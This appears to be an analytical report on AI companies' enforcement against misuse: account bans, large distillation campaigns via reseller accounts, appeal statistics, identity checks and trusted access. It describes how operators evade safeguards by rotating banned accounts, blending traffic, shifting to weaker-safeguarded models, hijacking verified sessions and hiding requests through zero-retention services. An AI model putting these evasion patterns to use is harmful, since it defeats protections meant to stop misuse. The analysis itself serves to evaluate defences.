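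A ban may also remove only a small part of an operation. In October 2026 OpenAI closed accounts behind a fake research centre that Russians were running in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre had recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and that most of its published work seemed to be their own research. The recruits could presumably continue that work without ChatGPT.

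### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest cases involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude and does not sell it in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

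The companies bought access from resellers who open accounts in bulk. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. A single request could look harmless, such as a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The requests stood out because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

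Anthropic does not say how long it took to notice any of the three campaigns. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign totaled 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic responded with new classifiers, tools for detecting coordinated accounts, and stricter checks on the types of account fraudsters used most often. It also shared technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. The September report gives the volumes Anthropic found later.

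| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |

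These figures provide no evidence that the February measures reduced the total. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the periods differ, but DeepSeek's campaign produced about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as Anthropic had previously found in total.

Bans had little effect on Alibaba's campaign because it could switch to other accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the campaign quickly moved its traffic to a second group. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. If replacing each of the 5,000 banned accounts cost $10, the total would be $50,000, or one cent for every 30 exchanges in the campaign.

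Making the answers less useful seems to have worked better. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The summary is less useful as training material, though some companies found ways around this. Anthropic also strengthened the safeguards on Claude Fable, its best generally available model. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. This is good evidence that the safeguards deterred copying of Fable, but also that they shifted it to other models.

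All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips. It based its attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some of the February cases, confirmation from other companies. Other AI companies have reported similar campaigns. OpenAI disclosed one that used more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026), and Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models.

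### What the reports cannot show

Threat reports describe abuse that a company caught and chose to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones. For a study of cyberattacks, Anthropic selected 832 banned accounts because it had enough detail about what their users had done. This sample probably leaves out people Anthropic stopped at once and everyone it missed.

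The companies' overall counts are not selected in this way, but they contain almost no detail. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025 and 2026) and *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
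| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned over 16 times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. The number of abusers may have grown much less, since one reseller can lose thousands of accounts and open thousands more. The count also includes people whose only violation was using Claude from an unsupported country.

The rise in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more carefully. Only 3.5% of banned accounts appealed. If the rest had been wrongly banned as often as those that appealed, the total would be 1.2 million wrongful bans instead of 42,000. The true figure is probably much closer to 42,000, because an honest customer has more reason to appeal than a reseller with thousands of spare accounts.

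These numbers don't show how much abuse Anthropic missed, and the advertising figures have the same gap. Estimating missed abuse by sampling is harder for AI companies because misuse of an AI model may be much rarer than scam advertising. If one account in 10,000 is abusive, a company would have to examine a million random accounts to find about 100 abusive ones. Sampling suspicious accounts more heavily, as Google did with advertisements in 2011, would reduce the work. But people or software would have to read private conversations, whereas advertisements are public.

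A company may already have a rough estimate of how often some kinds of abuse happen. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. If "millions" means two million and the ratio is three, scammers use it about 670,000 times a month. OpenAI doesn't give that count, and its ratio may be based only on scams it detected.

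An independent auditor could measure recall and detection lag without reading anyone's conversations. The auditor would open, say, 200 accounts, imitate known kinds of abuse with the company's permission, and record when the company closed each account. If it closed 120 within a month, its recall for those kinds of abuse would be about 60%, give or take seven percentage points. The test would not cover undiscovered methods.

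Companies could also publish the median time from an account's first violation to its ban, and the share of banned operators they find again within 30 days. The second figure would be a minimum for the share who return, because an operator who returns undetected looks like a new customer.

No law in force or due in 2027 appears to require these figures. The Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to report on moderation, enforcement and complaints, but only for certain features of Claude.ai. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company finds violations and acts on them. California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027, require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which they can do without estimating how much ordinary misuse they miss.

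### Moving to models that need no account

Bans do not stop people from running open-weight models on their own computers. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Because the finished system runs on local models, Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's engineering work with Claude but had no effect on the system. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons had also built offline simulation tools before it lost its accounts.

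OpenAI reported in February that a Chinese programme of covert online operations emphasised using Chinese models run locally. The two groups in its June report still used ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not know why. It also cannot tell how common it is for such groups to choose ChatGPT, because groups that use only local models never appear in its data.

The counter-argument is that the strongest models are still available only through accounts, and adversaries want them. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek have their own models but still worked hard to get Claude's answers. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models for several weeks because Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave only limited help, mostly with analysing data and designing studies.

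Distillation could shorten the few months by which open models trail the best closed ones. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says its safeguards do not carry over to the copy. If a company releases the copy openly, nobody can ban the people who misuse it.

### Identity checks and trusted access

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if it suspects them of reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Users may also have to verify their identity before using certain capabilities, according to *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, an unofficial copy of the company's help page.

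Such checks should hurt bulk resellers most, because a reseller with 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 identities, while someone planning a single attack needs only one. But the checks may not cost enough to stop a large company. If a false identity cost $50, replacing Alibaba's first 5,000 accounts would cost only $250,000, assuming anyone could supply that many.

Criminals can also use other people's real identities. One Russian-speaking group tricked people into completing genuine identity checks on other online services, then took over their verified sessions. Criminals who steal API keys avoid identity checks altogether, because the customer has already passed any checks. Like advertiser verification, these checks can confirm that an identity is real but not that the person using it is honest.

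For honest users, the main objection to identity verification is privacy. People ask AI models about their illnesses, legal problems and politics, and a verified account attaches a legal name to those questions. This is a particular danger for dissidents, since the September report describes Chinese and Iranian security agencies compiling files on them. Wrongful bans would also become harder to escape, because a user whose passport is on a blocklist cannot simply open another account with a new email address.

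Researchers complain that strict safeguards can block legitimate work. Anthropic restricts a wide range of biology questions on its recent models, but knowledge that may help someone make a weapon may also help someone make a vaccine. Trusted-access programmes are meant to solve this by keeping strict filters for the general public and giving approved users access to more of the model's abilities.

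Anthropic argues that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only if it has evidence about users and their institutions and keeps records of what users do, so that it can distinguish good uses from bad. It bases this partly on two researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, which can become either painkillers or poisons. Its classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons. Keeping records conflicts with the zero-retention services that some customers buy so that nobody stores their data. A covert platform for life scientists used one of these services to hide its requests.

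Checking credentials would not have resolved the chikungunya case, because the people involved were working scientists. Anthropic was worried about the experiments and their location at a military institute, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm. A trusted-access programme would therefore have to judge individual projects, which takes expert staff and could exclude good researchers outside well-known institutions.

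Special access also attracts fraud. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. Criminals have since tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked.
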